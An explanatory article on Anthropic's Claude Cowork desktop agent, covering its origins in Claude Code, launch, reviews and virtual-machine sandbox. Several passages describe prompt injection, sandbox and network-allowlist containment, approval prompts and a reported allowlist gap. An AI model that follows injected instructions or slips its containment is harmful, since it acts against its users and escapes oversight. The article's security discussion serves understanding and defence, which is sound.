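# Claude Cowork: Anthropic's desktop agent for office file tasks

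## Claude Code and its use for office work before Cowork

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for office tasks from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026 as a research preview, its term for an early release with known gaps, meant to help it learn how people use the product. Cowork runs inside the Claude desktop app. The user picks a folder on the computer and describes a job in ordinary language, and Cowork reads, edits and creates files in that folder until it has finished. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork* (2026), gives the examples of sorting a downloads folder, making an expenses spreadsheet from screenshots and drafting a report from scattered notes.

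Cowork shares its foundations with Claude Code, an older product that Anthropic made for programmers. During 2025, a fair number of people began using Claude Code for work unrelated to programming, which led to Cowork.

### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot only replies with text, so the user has to carry out any action the reply calls for, while an agent can take the action itself on the user's computer. The industry used the word "agent" loosely for years. In the blog post *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Simon Willison (2025) recalled collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users before he settled on defining an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

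A tool here is an operation such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a request in a fixed format. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, which then decides on the next step.

A small file task shows the difference. Anthropic's *Terminal guide for new users* suggests asking Claude Code to look at the screenshots on the Desktop and rename them by what each image contains. Suppose there are three. With a chatbot that has no access to the computer, the user uploads the images, reads three suggested names and renames the files by hand. With an agent, the loop that Anthropic sets out in its developer documentation would run roughly like this:

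1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model asks for a list of image files on the Desktop, and the harness returns three unhelpful names, each a date and a time.
2. The model asks to read all three files. Reading changes nothing, so the harness can open them at the same time. The images turn out to be a train ticket, a hotel bill and a sales chart.
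3. The model asks for commands that give the files new names. The harness runs these one after another, because operations that change files could otherwise get in each other's way.
4. The model asks for the list of files again and checks that the new names are there.
5. The model writes a short message about what it has renamed. This reply contains no tool request, and that ends the loop.

The model chose each step in this sequence as it worked. If one image had failed to open, the model would have received the error message, and the next step would have been different. A short question may take two or three turns of the loop, while a large job can take dozens of tool requests. Unless somebody has set a limit, the loop runs until the model stops making tool requests.

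The harness can also pause before the third step and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action. If the user refuses, the model usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue. Without this pause, the files have already changed by the time the user reads anything, which is the main practical difference between a chatbot's mistake and an agent's.

During a long job, every request and result is added to the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

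Because an agent acts on real files, engineers often run it in a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. One kind of sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one with its own operating system. A command that goes wrong there can damage the virtual machine and any files the user has shared with it, but should not affect anything else.

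Connectors and skills also extend what the agent can do. A connector lets Claude read from or act in another service, such as email or a document store; VentureBeat gives Asana, Notion and PayPal as examples. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells Claude how to do one kind of task. Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, described the origin of skills in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*. Some colleagues wanted Claude to fetch figures from the company's data warehouse. Instead of building a special tool, they wrote a plain text file saying where the data was and how to ask for it. This worked so well that they turned the pattern into a product feature.

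Prompt injection is an attack specific to this kind of system. Someone hides instructions in a file, web page or message, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if the user had given them. This is possible because the model receives a file's contents in the same stream of text as the user's request.

### A tool for programmers

Claude Code began as what Anthropic later called an internal engineering experiment, first meant to make the company's own developers more productive. Anthropic released it to the public as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). VentureBeat's account of Cowork incorrectly dates the release to late 2024.

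That first version ran in a terminal, a window where the user types commands and the computer shows the results as text. Programmers spend much of their day in one. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the tool could search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished code to GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work. The company said that in early testing Claude Code had needed only a single pass to complete tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand.

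Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, adding extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains code editors and a software kit that let outside developers build their own agents on the same core. It added a web version in October and a link to the chat service Slack in December. By November, six months after general release, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

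Claude Code could handle office tasks such as expense reports because they draw on the same abilities as programming. To write code the way a programmer does, a model has to find the right files, change them, run commands, check the results and try again. *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) observes that these abilities also let Claude read tables of data, search the web, draw charts and interpret figures. Code is also a good way to make office documents. When Claude produces an Excel spreadsheet or a PowerPoint deck, it writes a short Python program that builds the file, though the user may never see the program.

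By September 2025, Anthropic was using Claude Code internally for research, video creation and note-taking. It renamed the Claude Code SDK the Claude Agent SDK because "Code" had become too narrow, but Claude Code itself kept its name.

### What people used it for

The earliest detailed record of non-programmers using Claude Code is a set of interviews that Anthropic (2025) published with its own staff in July 2025. Lawyers had built a prototype "phone tree" that directed colleagues to the right lawyer, and marketers were generating hundreds of advertisements. Most of these people were still making software, though, even if they could not have written it themselves.

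The finance team's use of Claude Code was closer to what Cowork would do, because the staff had no coding experience and wanted a spreadsheet as the result. According to a longer version of Anthropic's report, the company's data engineers showed them how to describe a routine in a plain text file, such as opening a dashboard, taking figures from it, running queries and putting the result in Excel. Claude Code then carried out the whole routine and asked for missing details such as dates.

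Outside the company, people used Claude Code for more domestic tasks. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created it, listed some of them when Cowork came out, in an X post that VentureBeat quotes. People had used it to research holidays, build slide decks, clean up their email, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photographs from a hard drive, monitor plant growth and control an oven.

The list is good evidence that such uses existed but poor evidence of how common they were, since Cherny gave no numbers. The same post also praised Anthropic's agent and its Opus 4.5 model as the best available. Willison offered some support from outside the company. He wrote on launch day that he had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" in disguise for some time, because it could help with any computer task that code or terminal commands can accomplish, provided the user knew what they were doing.

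### The terminal and the name

Having to use a terminal was a serious obstacle for most office workers. On a Mac, a beginner following Anthropic's guide has to find the Terminal program, paste in a line of code that downloads and runs an installer, and then type a command to start Claude Code. Nothing in the window responds to a mouse click. The arrow keys move the cursor, and the Escape key interrupts Claude. If the installer has put the program in a folder that the computer does not search, Terminal shows the error "command not found", and the user has to enter another line of code to fix it. Windows has two command-line programs that look alike but take different commands, so the guide explains how to tell which one is open.

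Anthropic's own employees struggled to set up Claude Code. In the 2025 report, product designers called the setup "challenging for non-developers" and advised colleagues to get an engineer's help. An article from January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) describes Austin Lau, a marketer at the company who had never written a line of code and had to search Google for how to open a terminal when Claude Code first came out. He eventually got started with a guide that a colleague had posted for non-technical staff. A week later he had built two tools for producing advertisements, one of which cut the work on each ad from 30 minutes to 30 seconds. The difficulty was in getting started, and Lau had the advantage of working among people who knew the product, which an accountant elsewhere would not have.

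Lau had trouble with the terminal, and his first reaction to the launch was "I have zero idea what this product is for." The word "Code" made office workers think the product was for somebody else. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, argued that Claude Code needed an interface without a terminal and a name that would not scare away non-developers. Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Turned Claude Code Into Cowork* on the technology site eWeek, went further and called the name the product's "fatal flaw".

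By January 2026, Claude Code's name may well have been a bigger obstacle to office use than the terminal. Anthropic's tutorial *Claude Cowork, a research preview* says that "the terminal happened to be where Claude Code lived", but Claude Code also had a web version by then. Willison found that the Claude desktop app already had a Claude Code tab, labeled "Code", when the Cowork tab was added beside it. People who disliked terminals could have used that tab.

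Permission requests were a further obstacle once the agent was running. An agent may need to install other software to do a job, and a cautiously designed harness asks the user for permission first. Rieseberg gave the example of a lawyer who has to decide whether Claude may install Homebrew, a program that programmers use to install other programs on a Mac. The lawyer has no sensible basis for deciding, which Rieseberg cited as one reason for running Cowork in a virtual machine.

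### December 2025

Anthropic's explanations of why it made a separate product differ slightly over whose behaviour prompted it. In the launch post, Anthropic credits developers, who first used Claude Code for programming and then "for almost everything else". On the product page, *Claude Cowork*, it begins with its own Marketing and Data teams, which had started using Claude Code instead of the ordinary chat window, and adds that it saw the same pattern outside the company.

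Rieseberg said on the podcast that over December 2025 the team noticed more and more people using Claude Code who were not comfortable in a terminal, and also more who were comfortable there but were using it for work other than coding. They were managing expenses, filling out receipts and organising notes. Rieseberg mentioned a wave of enthusiasm for using it with Obsidian, a note-taking program that keeps each note as a plain text file, a format Claude Code handles well. Anthropic wanted to build on this and bring the same abilities to people who were, in his phrase, not "terminal native".

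Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) attributes the December rise in use to developers and hobbyists having time over the winter to experiment with the advanced model behind Claude Code. Better models and free time probably both contributed, but Anthropic has published no usage figures that would separate their effects or show how large the rise was. Anthropic had already been testing internal prototypes of an agent for people who do not program for about a year and a half, and the December users gave it a reason to release one.

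## The release of 12 January 2026

When Anthropic released Cowork, only subscribers to Claude Max could use it, and only on a Mac. Max cost $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers got the Cowork tab by updating the Claude desktop app. People on other plans could join a waitlist.

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company opened Cowork to Claude Pro, its $20 plan, on 16 January, still only on the Mac. Team and Enterprise plans, which organisations buy for their staff, followed on 23 January. Cowork was on by default for these customers, and an owner who did not want it had to turn it off, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. As of March 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in an organisation's audit logs, which it uses to check what people have done with its software.

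Cowork launched on 12 January, though some reports date the launch to 13 January. In *Introducing Labs* (2026), dated 13 January, Anthropic wrote that Cowork had launched "yesterday". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Cowork is a more accessible version of Claude Code* (2026) is time-stamped 8.05 pm US Eastern time on the 12th. The later date seems to come mostly from articles that appeared the next morning. Time zones may have added to the confusion, since 8.05 pm Eastern on the 12th was already the 13th in Europe and Asia.

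### What a user could do with it

A Cowork session began much like an ordinary chat. The user opened the tab, chose a folder and typed what they wanted done. The tab also offered sample prompts, such as "Organize files" and "Prep for the day". Claude then made a plan and worked through it, while a sidebar showed the steps, the files in use and anything Claude had produced.

In Cowork, users could queue further tasks or comments while Claude was still working, and Claude could work on several tasks in parallel. Anthropic compared this to leaving messages for a coworker. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) contrasts it with Claude's chat window, where users had to let each reply finish before sending another message. A single Cowork task could run for half an hour, an hour or sometimes longer without anyone telling Claude to continue.

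The launch post's three examples are a sorted downloads folder, an expenses spreadsheet made from screenshots, and a report drafted from notes. Some are easier to check than others. A user who opens a badly sorted folder will see the problem immediately, and anyone patient enough can compare the spreadsheet with the screenshots. To check the report, the user has to know the notes well enough to notice what Claude left out or misread.

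Cowork could also work beyond the user's folder, through any connectors the user had already set up for Claude. Anthropic's tutorial *Cowork, a research preview* suggests asking Claude to search an inbox and calendar for the details of a week in Lisbon, look up the weather and restaurants online, and put an itinerary in a document. Another sample task has Claude read every document in a folder of contracts and summarise the key terms, renewal dates and obligations. Cowork also came with a first set of skills for making documents and presentations.

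For tasks on websites, the user could pair Cowork with Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms. Every pointed out that this gave Claude access to sites where the user was already logged in, including Gmail and social media.

Much of Cowork existed before January. Claude could already make Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files in September 2025, skills had been available since October, and since 18 December the desktop app could hand browser work to Claude in Chrome. Cowork combined these features with an agent that worked directly on the user's files. In the ordinary chat window, the user still had to upload the material and save the results in the right place.

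The user decided which folders and connectors Claude could see, and the company said Claude would ask before taking any significant action. Anthropic also warned that Claude could delete files if instructed to, and that text on the internet might contain prompt injections.

### What was missing

Cowork lacked many features that Claude's ordinary chat already had. It ran only on Macs, not on Windows, the web or phones. Sessions stayed on the computer where they had started. Projects, which keep related work together, were unavailable in Cowork, as was Memory, which lets Claude carry what it knows about the user between conversations. Users could not share a session or move an existing conversation from chat to Cowork.

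Early users found other limits. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription business Every, complained in Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026) that he could work in only one folder at a time and that the interface was a little confusing, though he called these small complaints, really just feature requests. *Claude Coworks*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a list in which Tibor Blaho noted that Cowork used up more of a subscriber's allowance than regular chat and that the app had to stay open during a task. Having to keep the app open fit poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that users start a job, step away and come back to finished work. The session could also end if the computer went to sleep.

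In the launch post, Anthropic said it planned to add a Windows version and syncing across devices, but gave no dates. It released the Windows version on 10 February. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, as it stood in November 2026, Cowork also ran on the web and phones and had projects and memory, but users still could not share sessions.

### The first reviews

On launch day, Willison tried Cowork on a folder of unfinished blog posts. He asked which recent drafts he had not published and which of those were closest to ready. Claude found 46 files from the previous three months, ran 44 searches of his site and recommended three drafts. Willison called this a good response, although one of the three had already appeared in a software project's documentation; Claude had checked only his blog, as he had asked. Willison also ran into a display bug that squeezed one result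 into a thin column.

His answer to how Cowork differed from Claude Code was "not a lot". As far as he could tell, it was ordinary Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox that Anthropic had already set up, so users did not need to know what a sandbox was. He meant this as praise, because he thought Claude Code had a great deal of value that a general audience had not yet been able to use.

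Other people who knew Claude Code well mostly agreed about what Cowork was, and some saw little reason to switch. In reactions thezvi collected, Dean W. Ball said it was basically what he had expected and doubted it would be more useful to him than Claude Code, though he liked some touches in the interface. Claire Vo described it as roughly Claude Code inside a Mac app. She got better results from it than from ordinary chat, but found that it asked for approval too often when opening files and showed technical material, such as the code behind a document, that could confuse the non-programmers it was for.

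Every's testers rated the concept green and the execution yellow. One of them, Kieran Klaassen, called the interface "janky" but thought the product was new and saw no other company attempting it. Every also judged Cowork less robust than Claude Code and advised readers who wanted polish to wait a few weeks. Every had access a few hours before the public, and Anthropic staff joined its livestreamed test.

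Nearly all of these early opinions came from people who were already enthusiastic about AI tools. As thezvi remarked, few ordinary users had a Max subscription, so there was little evidence about the office workers Anthropic was targeting. The collection includes one favourable anecdote, from a man whose mother had taken to Cowork after struggling with an earlier way of letting Claude control a Windows computer.

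A more useful test for an ordinary buyer came at the end of the first week, when the reviewer for Tech Brew's *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I'm finally at inbox zero* (2026) paid $100 and gave Cowork a range of household and office chores. It sorted a chaotic desktop by file type without disturbing existing folders. It also found a month of receipts in the reviewer's email, downloaded them and added up the spending correctly, if slowly. Claude then spent an hour or two deleting and organising the inbox's more than 10,000 messages under very detailed rules, which cut the account's storage use from 64% to 31%.

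Some simpler requests failed. Claude could not find and summarise a PDF that the reviewer had downloaded that day, and replied only that the file was too large. When asked for the past day's technology news, it kept returning older stories. It could not add a to-do list to Apple's Reminders app until the reviewer installed Claude Code, even though Cowork was meant to spare people the difficulty of using Claude Code. Nearly every step also brought up an approval prompt, which Tech Brew found understandable for security reasons but cumbersome. Tech Brew concluded that Cowork was not worth $100 a month but might be worth $20, the price of the Pro plan, whose subscribers had just gained access.

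Duke University's *What Claude Cowork actually does and what it doesn't* (2026) describes a February trial in which Cowork worked until the internet connection dropped for a couple of minutes. Cowork then hung, and neither reopening the app nor restarting the computer fixed it. A colleague offered diagnostic steps from ChatGPT because Claude was unavailable on that Mac. The writer was forgiving because Cowork was a research preview.

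### Whether success with code carries over

Workers and managers were complaining about "workslop", AI-made work so full of mistakes that somebody has to spend more time correcting it. Anthropic told Axios that it had given Cowork the same architecture as Claude Code because of this concern. It argued that engineers relied on Claude Code for production work and would not trust a tool whose output needed constant cleaning up.

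In *Why Cowork can't work*, the newsletter writer benn gives a reason to doubt that the engineers' experience is a good guide to office work. Someone who asks for a program can test whether it works and need not care how the code reads. But people judge the sender of an email by its writing. If it sounds like a chatbot, it has partly failed even if every fact is right, and benn thinks it is very hard to make a language model write convincingly in a particular person's voice.

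The objection is a good one, but it applies much more to drafting a report from notes than to sorting a downloads folder, where style doesn't matter. benn accepts that Cowork is probably quite good at individual jobs such as tidying a desktop. Tech Brew's trial does not settle the matter, because none of the chores it lists required Claude to write in the reviewer's name.

### Startups and larger rivals

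The business press was more interested in how Cowork might affect other companies. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, a report for Fortune, that the launch had worried startup founders. Dozens of AI startups had raised money to organise files, generate documents or extract data, and Cowork now did some of each as part of a Claude subscription. Many startups build their products on models from companies like Anthropic, so their supplier had become a competitor. They usually reply that they can keep customers by knowing a particular industry better or by designing a product that suits a particular job better.

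Nolan named no startup that had lost business, and one day after the launch it was too early for figures. But according to thezvi, one small company, Eigent, quickly admitted that the release had killed its product. This suggests Cowork had closer predecessors than Every's testers realised.

Both Nolan and VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* presented Cowork as a challenge to Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant was already competing for office customers. Nolan thought Anthropic might have an edge because it was adapting an agent already proven with programmers, while a rival might have to build an assistant from scratch. Willison expected the advantage to be temporary and said he would be very surprised if Google and OpenAI did not release something similar.

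## How the first version carried out a task

When a user gave Cowork a task in January 2026, the Claude app started a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. The app made the folder the user had chosen visible inside this machine and ran Claude Code there as the agent. The language model ran on Anthropic's servers.

The launch post did not mention the virtual machine, and Willison worked out much of the design himself. While testing Cowork, he noticed that it referred to his folder by an unfamiliar location beginning with "/sessions", and guessed that the app had placed his files in some kind of container. He then told Claude Code to look through the Claude app's files, and it found that the app used Apple's Virtualization framework, which runs virtual machines on macOS. On 13 January he also asked Cowork for a detailed report on its environment. He posted both results online as simonw (2026),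 in *Linux Container Environment Report*.

Claude wrote both reports, so they need some checking. The longer one has a diagram that puts the virtual machine inside Bubblewrap, a sandboxing program for Linux. A reader asked whether the two should be reversed, and they should. In *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, a security practitioner reports finding Bubblewrap on the virtual machine's own disk. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* confirmed the reports' main points in May 2026.

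### Starting the virtual machine

The virtual machine ran Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux. It had four processor cores, just under 4 GB of memory and two disks of 10 GB each, one for the operating system and one for the files of individual sessions. The app had to download the operating system before it could run its first task. The Mac needed an Apple processor and macOS 13 or later.

*A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization* reproduces logs of one startup on a Mac. Linux was running one second after the app requested the virtual machine. It connected to the app eight seconds after the request, and the Claude Code software was in place a second later. The Claude process for the session began about three minutes after that and ran for 34 minutes. A host of Latent Space said that startup sometimes seemed to take 30 seconds. Rieseberg thought it should be faster than that, but agreed that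 it would always be slower than running Claude Code directly on the computer.

Each session had its own user account on the Linux system, with a name made of three random words. Willison's was "zealous-bold-ramanujan". The account had no administrator rights and could not open other sessions' files.

The app shared the chosen folder with the virtual machine instead of copying it, so the Linux system could open the Mac's files as if they were on its own disk. When Claude saved a spreadsheet in the folder, the file went directly to the Mac, and the user didn't need to download anything. Files that Claude deleted from the folder were also deleted from the Mac.

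The agent loop then began. Claude Code carried out the model's tool requests on the Linux system and sent the results to Anthropic's servers, so whatever Claude read in a file left the Mac, although the file itself stayed there. Each turn of the loop needed an internet connection. According to Duke University, this arrangement caused the hang in its February trial, when the virtual machine was still running on the Mac but the part of the system on Anthropic's servers was no longer tracking the task.

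### Willison's blog drafts

Willison's launch-day test, in which he asked which of his unpublished drafts were closest to ready, shows what such a task looked like.

Claude first ran a single Linux command that searched the folder for text and web-page files changed within the past 90 days and listed each one with its size and date. Willison had asked for drafts he had started in the last three months, but the command went by the date of the last change. It would therefore also have picked up a two-year-old draft if he had corrected a typing error in it the week before. Willison did not report any such problem, but few office workers would read the command closely enough to notice one.

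Claude said it would read each of the 46 files to find its title and topic, and then ran 44 searches of Willison's site. It ranked its three suggestions and gave a short reason for each.

Claude's first choice was "Frequently Argued Questions about LLMs", a long piece that it thought needed only a final review. The second was a shorter piece about tools for viewing a coding agent's work as a timeline. Claude found that Willison had published something related on 25 December, but judged it to be a different or earlier piece. The third was a guide for plugin authors upgrading to a new version of Datasette, Willison's open-source data tool.

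Claude was wrong about the upgrade guide, which was already in Datasette's documentation and which Willison had never meant for his blog. Claude's searches correctly showed that the guide was not on the blog, but Claude then described it as apparently unpublished. A colleague who knew Willison's projects might have checked the documentation, but Claude had only a folder with "blog" in its name and the results of searching one site.

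So far Claude had only read the drafts. Willison then asked for a page of "exciting animated encouragements" to make him finish the first one. Claude wrote a file he could open in a browser, with falling emoji, a button that set off confetti and a progress bar reading "95% ready". Claude had earlier told him the draft was very close to ready, but had not given a percentage.

### Files, passwords and the network

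On the Mac's disk, the virtual machine could access only the folder that the user had chosen and a few others that the app supplied, which held Claude's settings, its skills and any uploaded files. A command that looked for the user's photo library would have found nothing. This limit was much firmer than an instruction to leave other files alone, which a model might misread or a prompt injection might override.

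Saved passwords stayed in the macOS keychain, which is encrypted. The virtual machine identified itself to Anthropic's servers with a temporary token that applied to one session and had fewer permissions than the user's own login. Anthropic can cancel such a token without cancelling the user's login.

None of this protected a password that the user had typed into a document in the connected folder. Connectors and the Chrome extension also let Claude bypass the boundary by acting in accounts outside the virtual machine. Willison's session was connected to Chrome and to Cloudflare, an internet services company.

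The folder a user approves may contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file or folder, which can be outside the approved one. Anthropic warns that software like Cowork has to find out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may open it. If the software checks only the link's own location, the agent can follow the link to files outside the approved folder.

Commands inside the virtual machine could reach the internet only through proxies, programs that pass on or refuse each request. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) wrote that by default only requests to a specific list of domains got through, which made it harder for a prompt injection to send the user's files to an attacker. In late February, the list had 22 entries on the Mac examined in *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, including Anthropic's servers, Ubuntu's update servers and the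 sites from which programmers download Python and JavaScript packages.

With this list, Claude could download a tool for reading an unusual type of file, but a script it wrote could not send that file directly to websites that weren't on it. The list included Anthropic's own servers, which left a gap that outside researchers soon found. Users could also extend the list in the settings. Web searches used a separate search tool, which the app listed as a connector, so the list did not prevent the 44 searches in Willison's test.

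Further restrictions inside the Linux system included Bubblewrap and a filter on which operating system functions programs could use. Anthropic counts six main protections in all. Two worked from outside the Linux system and would have held even if Claude had gained full administrator control inside it. The app also guarded against tampering with the virtual machine. When the security practitioner tried to add a monitoring tool to the virtual machine's system disk, the app detected the change and rebuilt the machine.

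### A computer for Claude

Rieseberg gave three reasons for using a virtual machine in a comment on the forum Hacker News, where he introduced himself as Felix from Anthropic. The first was that Claude solves many problems by writing custom scripts, and it needs a computer where it can run them and install the software they depend on. Anthropic did not want that to be the user's own computer.

Rieseberg told Latent Space that an ordinary laptop probably won't have Python or Node.js, two common programs for running scripts, and that many employers don't let staff install software. The virtual machine came with both, along with tools for converting office documents, extracting tables from PDFs and recognising text in images. Rieseberg compared an agent without a computer to a developer whose employer emails them code and expects the new code back by email.

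His second reason was that a virtual machine let Anthropic give firmer guarantees about what Claude could and could not do. He wrote that other kinds of sandbox satisfied the company less "for a few reasons", which he did not name in the comment.

The third was the safety of people who cannot judge technical commands, such as the lawyer in Rieseberg's example about installing Homebrew. Anthropic's example is the command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file with a name ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. Claude's first command in Willison's test had the same basic form, but it used `ls -la`, which lists files, instead of `rm`. An accountant who saw the two commands in approval prompts would be unlikely to know which was harmless.

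Claude can run most commands inside the virtual machine without asking, because the virtual machine limits the damage they can do. Tech Brew's reviewer still saw an approval prompt at nearly every step. Many of those prompts may have appeared because much of the trial took place in the reviewer's email, which the virtual machine did not protect. Claire Vo also complained that Cowork asked too often, but she was describing prompts to open files, which the email explanation does not cover.

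The design had drawbacks, and disk space annoyed users most. One Hacker News user clicked the Cowork button by accident and discovered a week later that the app had put a virtual machine file on the disk, which the Mac listed as 10 GB. Rieseberg said this figure was misleading because the empty part of the virtual disk took up no real space. But according to the report that simonw posted, the virtual machine's system disk was 75% full, so the file probably still took up about 7 GB. People who ran macOS in a virtual machine could not use Cowork at all, because it failed to start a second virtual machine inside the first.

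Company security teams also objected because the software they often install to track what programs do on employees' computers could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The arrangement was also fragile because the agent loop depended on the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Claude could not tell the user what had gone wrong. Anthropic later moved the loop out onto the user's computer and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine, according to its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Code now runs on Anthropic's servers, according to the company's *Getting started with Cowork*.

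### Claude Code's lighter sandbox

When programmers ran Claude Code on their own computers, it didn't use a virtual machine. At first it could read files freely but asked permission before changing them, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable for programmers, who can usually read the commands. But within weeks, users were getting tired of the prompts and paying less attention to them.

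In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced an optional sandbox for Claude Code. The sandbox used the operating system's own restrictions on programs, through Seatbelt on a Mac and Bubblewrap on Linux. Claude could change files only in the folder it was working in and connect only to approved servers, but within those limits it could run commands without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced approval prompts by 84%.

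This sandbox started quickly and took up little space, but by default it let Claude read files elsewhere on the disk, though not change them. Claude could not see those files from inside Cowork's virtual machine.

Claude Code and Cowork also handled exceptions differently. When Claude Code needed something outside its limits, it could ask the user, and a part of the program outside the sandbox decided whether the restrictions applied to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click could get a command past those restrictions. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no part of it had the authority to let a command run outside it.

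Claude described its sandbox at length when Willison asked about it, so Anthropic's statement that Claude ran there with "no awareness it was sandboxed" cannot be quite right. The statement may be truer of how the commands worked, since Claude used Linux like an ordinary user and had no special procedure for leaving the sandbox.

Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether Cowork needed a virtual machine. One preferred Seatbelt, which OpenAI used for its own coding agent, and complained that the virtual machine only limited what Cowork could do, took up space and caused lag. Another replied that Seatbelt was "barely good for anything". A third thought the virtual machine was the best part of Cowork, noting that some professionals ran agents on a separate Mac Mini, which ordinary users would never do.

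The lighter sandbox is a fair compromise for programmers, who may want an agent to use the tools already on their computers and can often spot a dangerous command. Most of Cowork's intended users had no such tools and could not have checked the commands, so the case for the virtual machine was stronger for them.

### Planning and instructions

The two products also gave the model different instructions. Rieseberg told Latent Space that most of the smaller features that made Cowork better at certain tasks were in its system prompt, the standing instructions an app sends to the model with the user's request.

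In early 2026, a user extracted an unofficial copy of Anthropic's instructions for Cowork, though the wording may have changed since launch day. Under these instructions, Claude was to ask multiple-choice questions before starting almost any real work. If someone wanted a presentation, for example, it was to ask about the audience, length, tone and main points. It could skip the questions when the request was clear and detailed.

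Claude then had to make a to-do list, which the app displayed to the user, and end it with a check of its own work. The check could involve redoing the arithmetic with a script, comparing two versions of a file or looking at a screenshot of the result. For especially important work, Claude had to give the check to a subagent, a separate instance of Claude with its own task. Before creating any document, it had to read the skill for that type of file, even for a simple request such as a PowerPoint with a slide for each month of pregnancy.

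In Willison's test, Claude started work without asking him any questions, presumably because his request was detailed enough. If it had asked where else he published his writing, it might have left the Datasette guide off the list.

Claude Code had the same tools as Cowork for planning and asking questions. Rieseberg said that Cowork used them more because people tended to give it longer jobs, which were more ambiguous. He did not want Claude to work for four hours and produce the wrong thing. One of the podcast's hosts thought Cowork planned further ahead than Claude Code, and liked being able to edit its nine-step plan before it started. Rieseberg attributed the difference to the instructions and the kind of work people gave it, and said there was no "secret sauce".

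Anthropic also tested the products on different work, judging Claude Code mainly on software engineering tasks and Cowork on finance and legal work, as well as personal jobs such as managing a mortgage. The team took the full record of a session, including the tools available to Claude, adjusted something, and measured how the replies and finished files changed. An adjustment that helped with office work could make Claude worse at programming, so the team sometimes had to choose between the two. Rieseberg was not sure that such differences would still matter after another three generations of models. He was inclined to give Claude more tools, make them safe and wait for the next model, rather than put too much effort into correcting the current one.

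## How Cowork was built, and what Claude Code wrote

Cowork was built around Claude Code, and Anthropic says Claude Code also wrote nearly all of the new code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, made the claim on X when Cowork came out. Axios quotes him as saying that Anthropic had used Claude Code to build "all" of Cowork, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* quotes him as saying "pretty much" all of the code.

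The second version is probably safer. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 January that AI now wrote 100% of Cherny's code. But a spokesperson put the figure at about 90% for Claude Code and between 70% and 90% for the whole company, so people were still writing about a tenth of the code even for Cherny's own product.

Felix Rieseberg, one of Cowork's engineers, said in January that the team had built Cowork in a week and a half, and he confirmed this on a livestream with Dan Shipper, according to VentureBeat.

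### What the people did

Rieseberg told Axios that the team described what it needed, let Claude handle the implementation and guided it as the work went on. The team spent more time on decisions about the product and its architecture than on writing code line by line. One decision was whether Claude should work on the user's computer or on Anthropic's servers. Rieseberg later said choosing the user's computer had affected the product and its users more than any other decision.

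Latent Space describes the team as "orchestrating" multiple Claude Code instances, and Rieseberg gave bug fixing as an example. During the first week of development, he went through crash reports in an internal tool, picked out the ones that looked fixable and told Claude to fix them. Then he realised he could hand over the picking as well. By March he had Cowork read the whole list, set aside crashes that came from the operating system, and write a text file of instructions for each remaining bug. Cowork then started a separate remote Claude Code session for each file while Rieseberg went to his next meeting.

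It is unclear from Rieseberg's remarks how closely anyone read Claude's code before the release. "Steering" could mean checking every change, or trying out the app and telling Claude what was wrong with it. The difference is significant because the app can delete a user's files.

### Ten days, and a year and a half

The ten days before Cowork's release included some of the decisions about what to release as well as the coding. In April 2026, Rieseberg told Matt Turck, who hosts the MAD Podcast, that it was accurate that his team had "sprinted on this for the last ten days", according to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic Just Changed Software Again*. When the team met ten days before the release, it thought it should probably release something but was still asking what that would be and what it could do.

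Cherny had suggested that Rieseberg ship something, probably by Friday. Rieseberg bargained for Monday so he would have the weekend. Cowork came out on Monday, 12 January. Ten days earlier was 2 January, just after the holidays during which Rieseberg says he became convinced the product was worth making.

In the Latent Space interview in March, Rieseberg himself had brought up the earlier work as an important qualifier to the ten-day figure. He said Anthropic had been making prototypes of this kind for "easily a year and a half", which would put the first ones around September 2024, months before Claude Code's public release. Anthropic never released most of them, but the team picked the pieces it wanted for Cowork.

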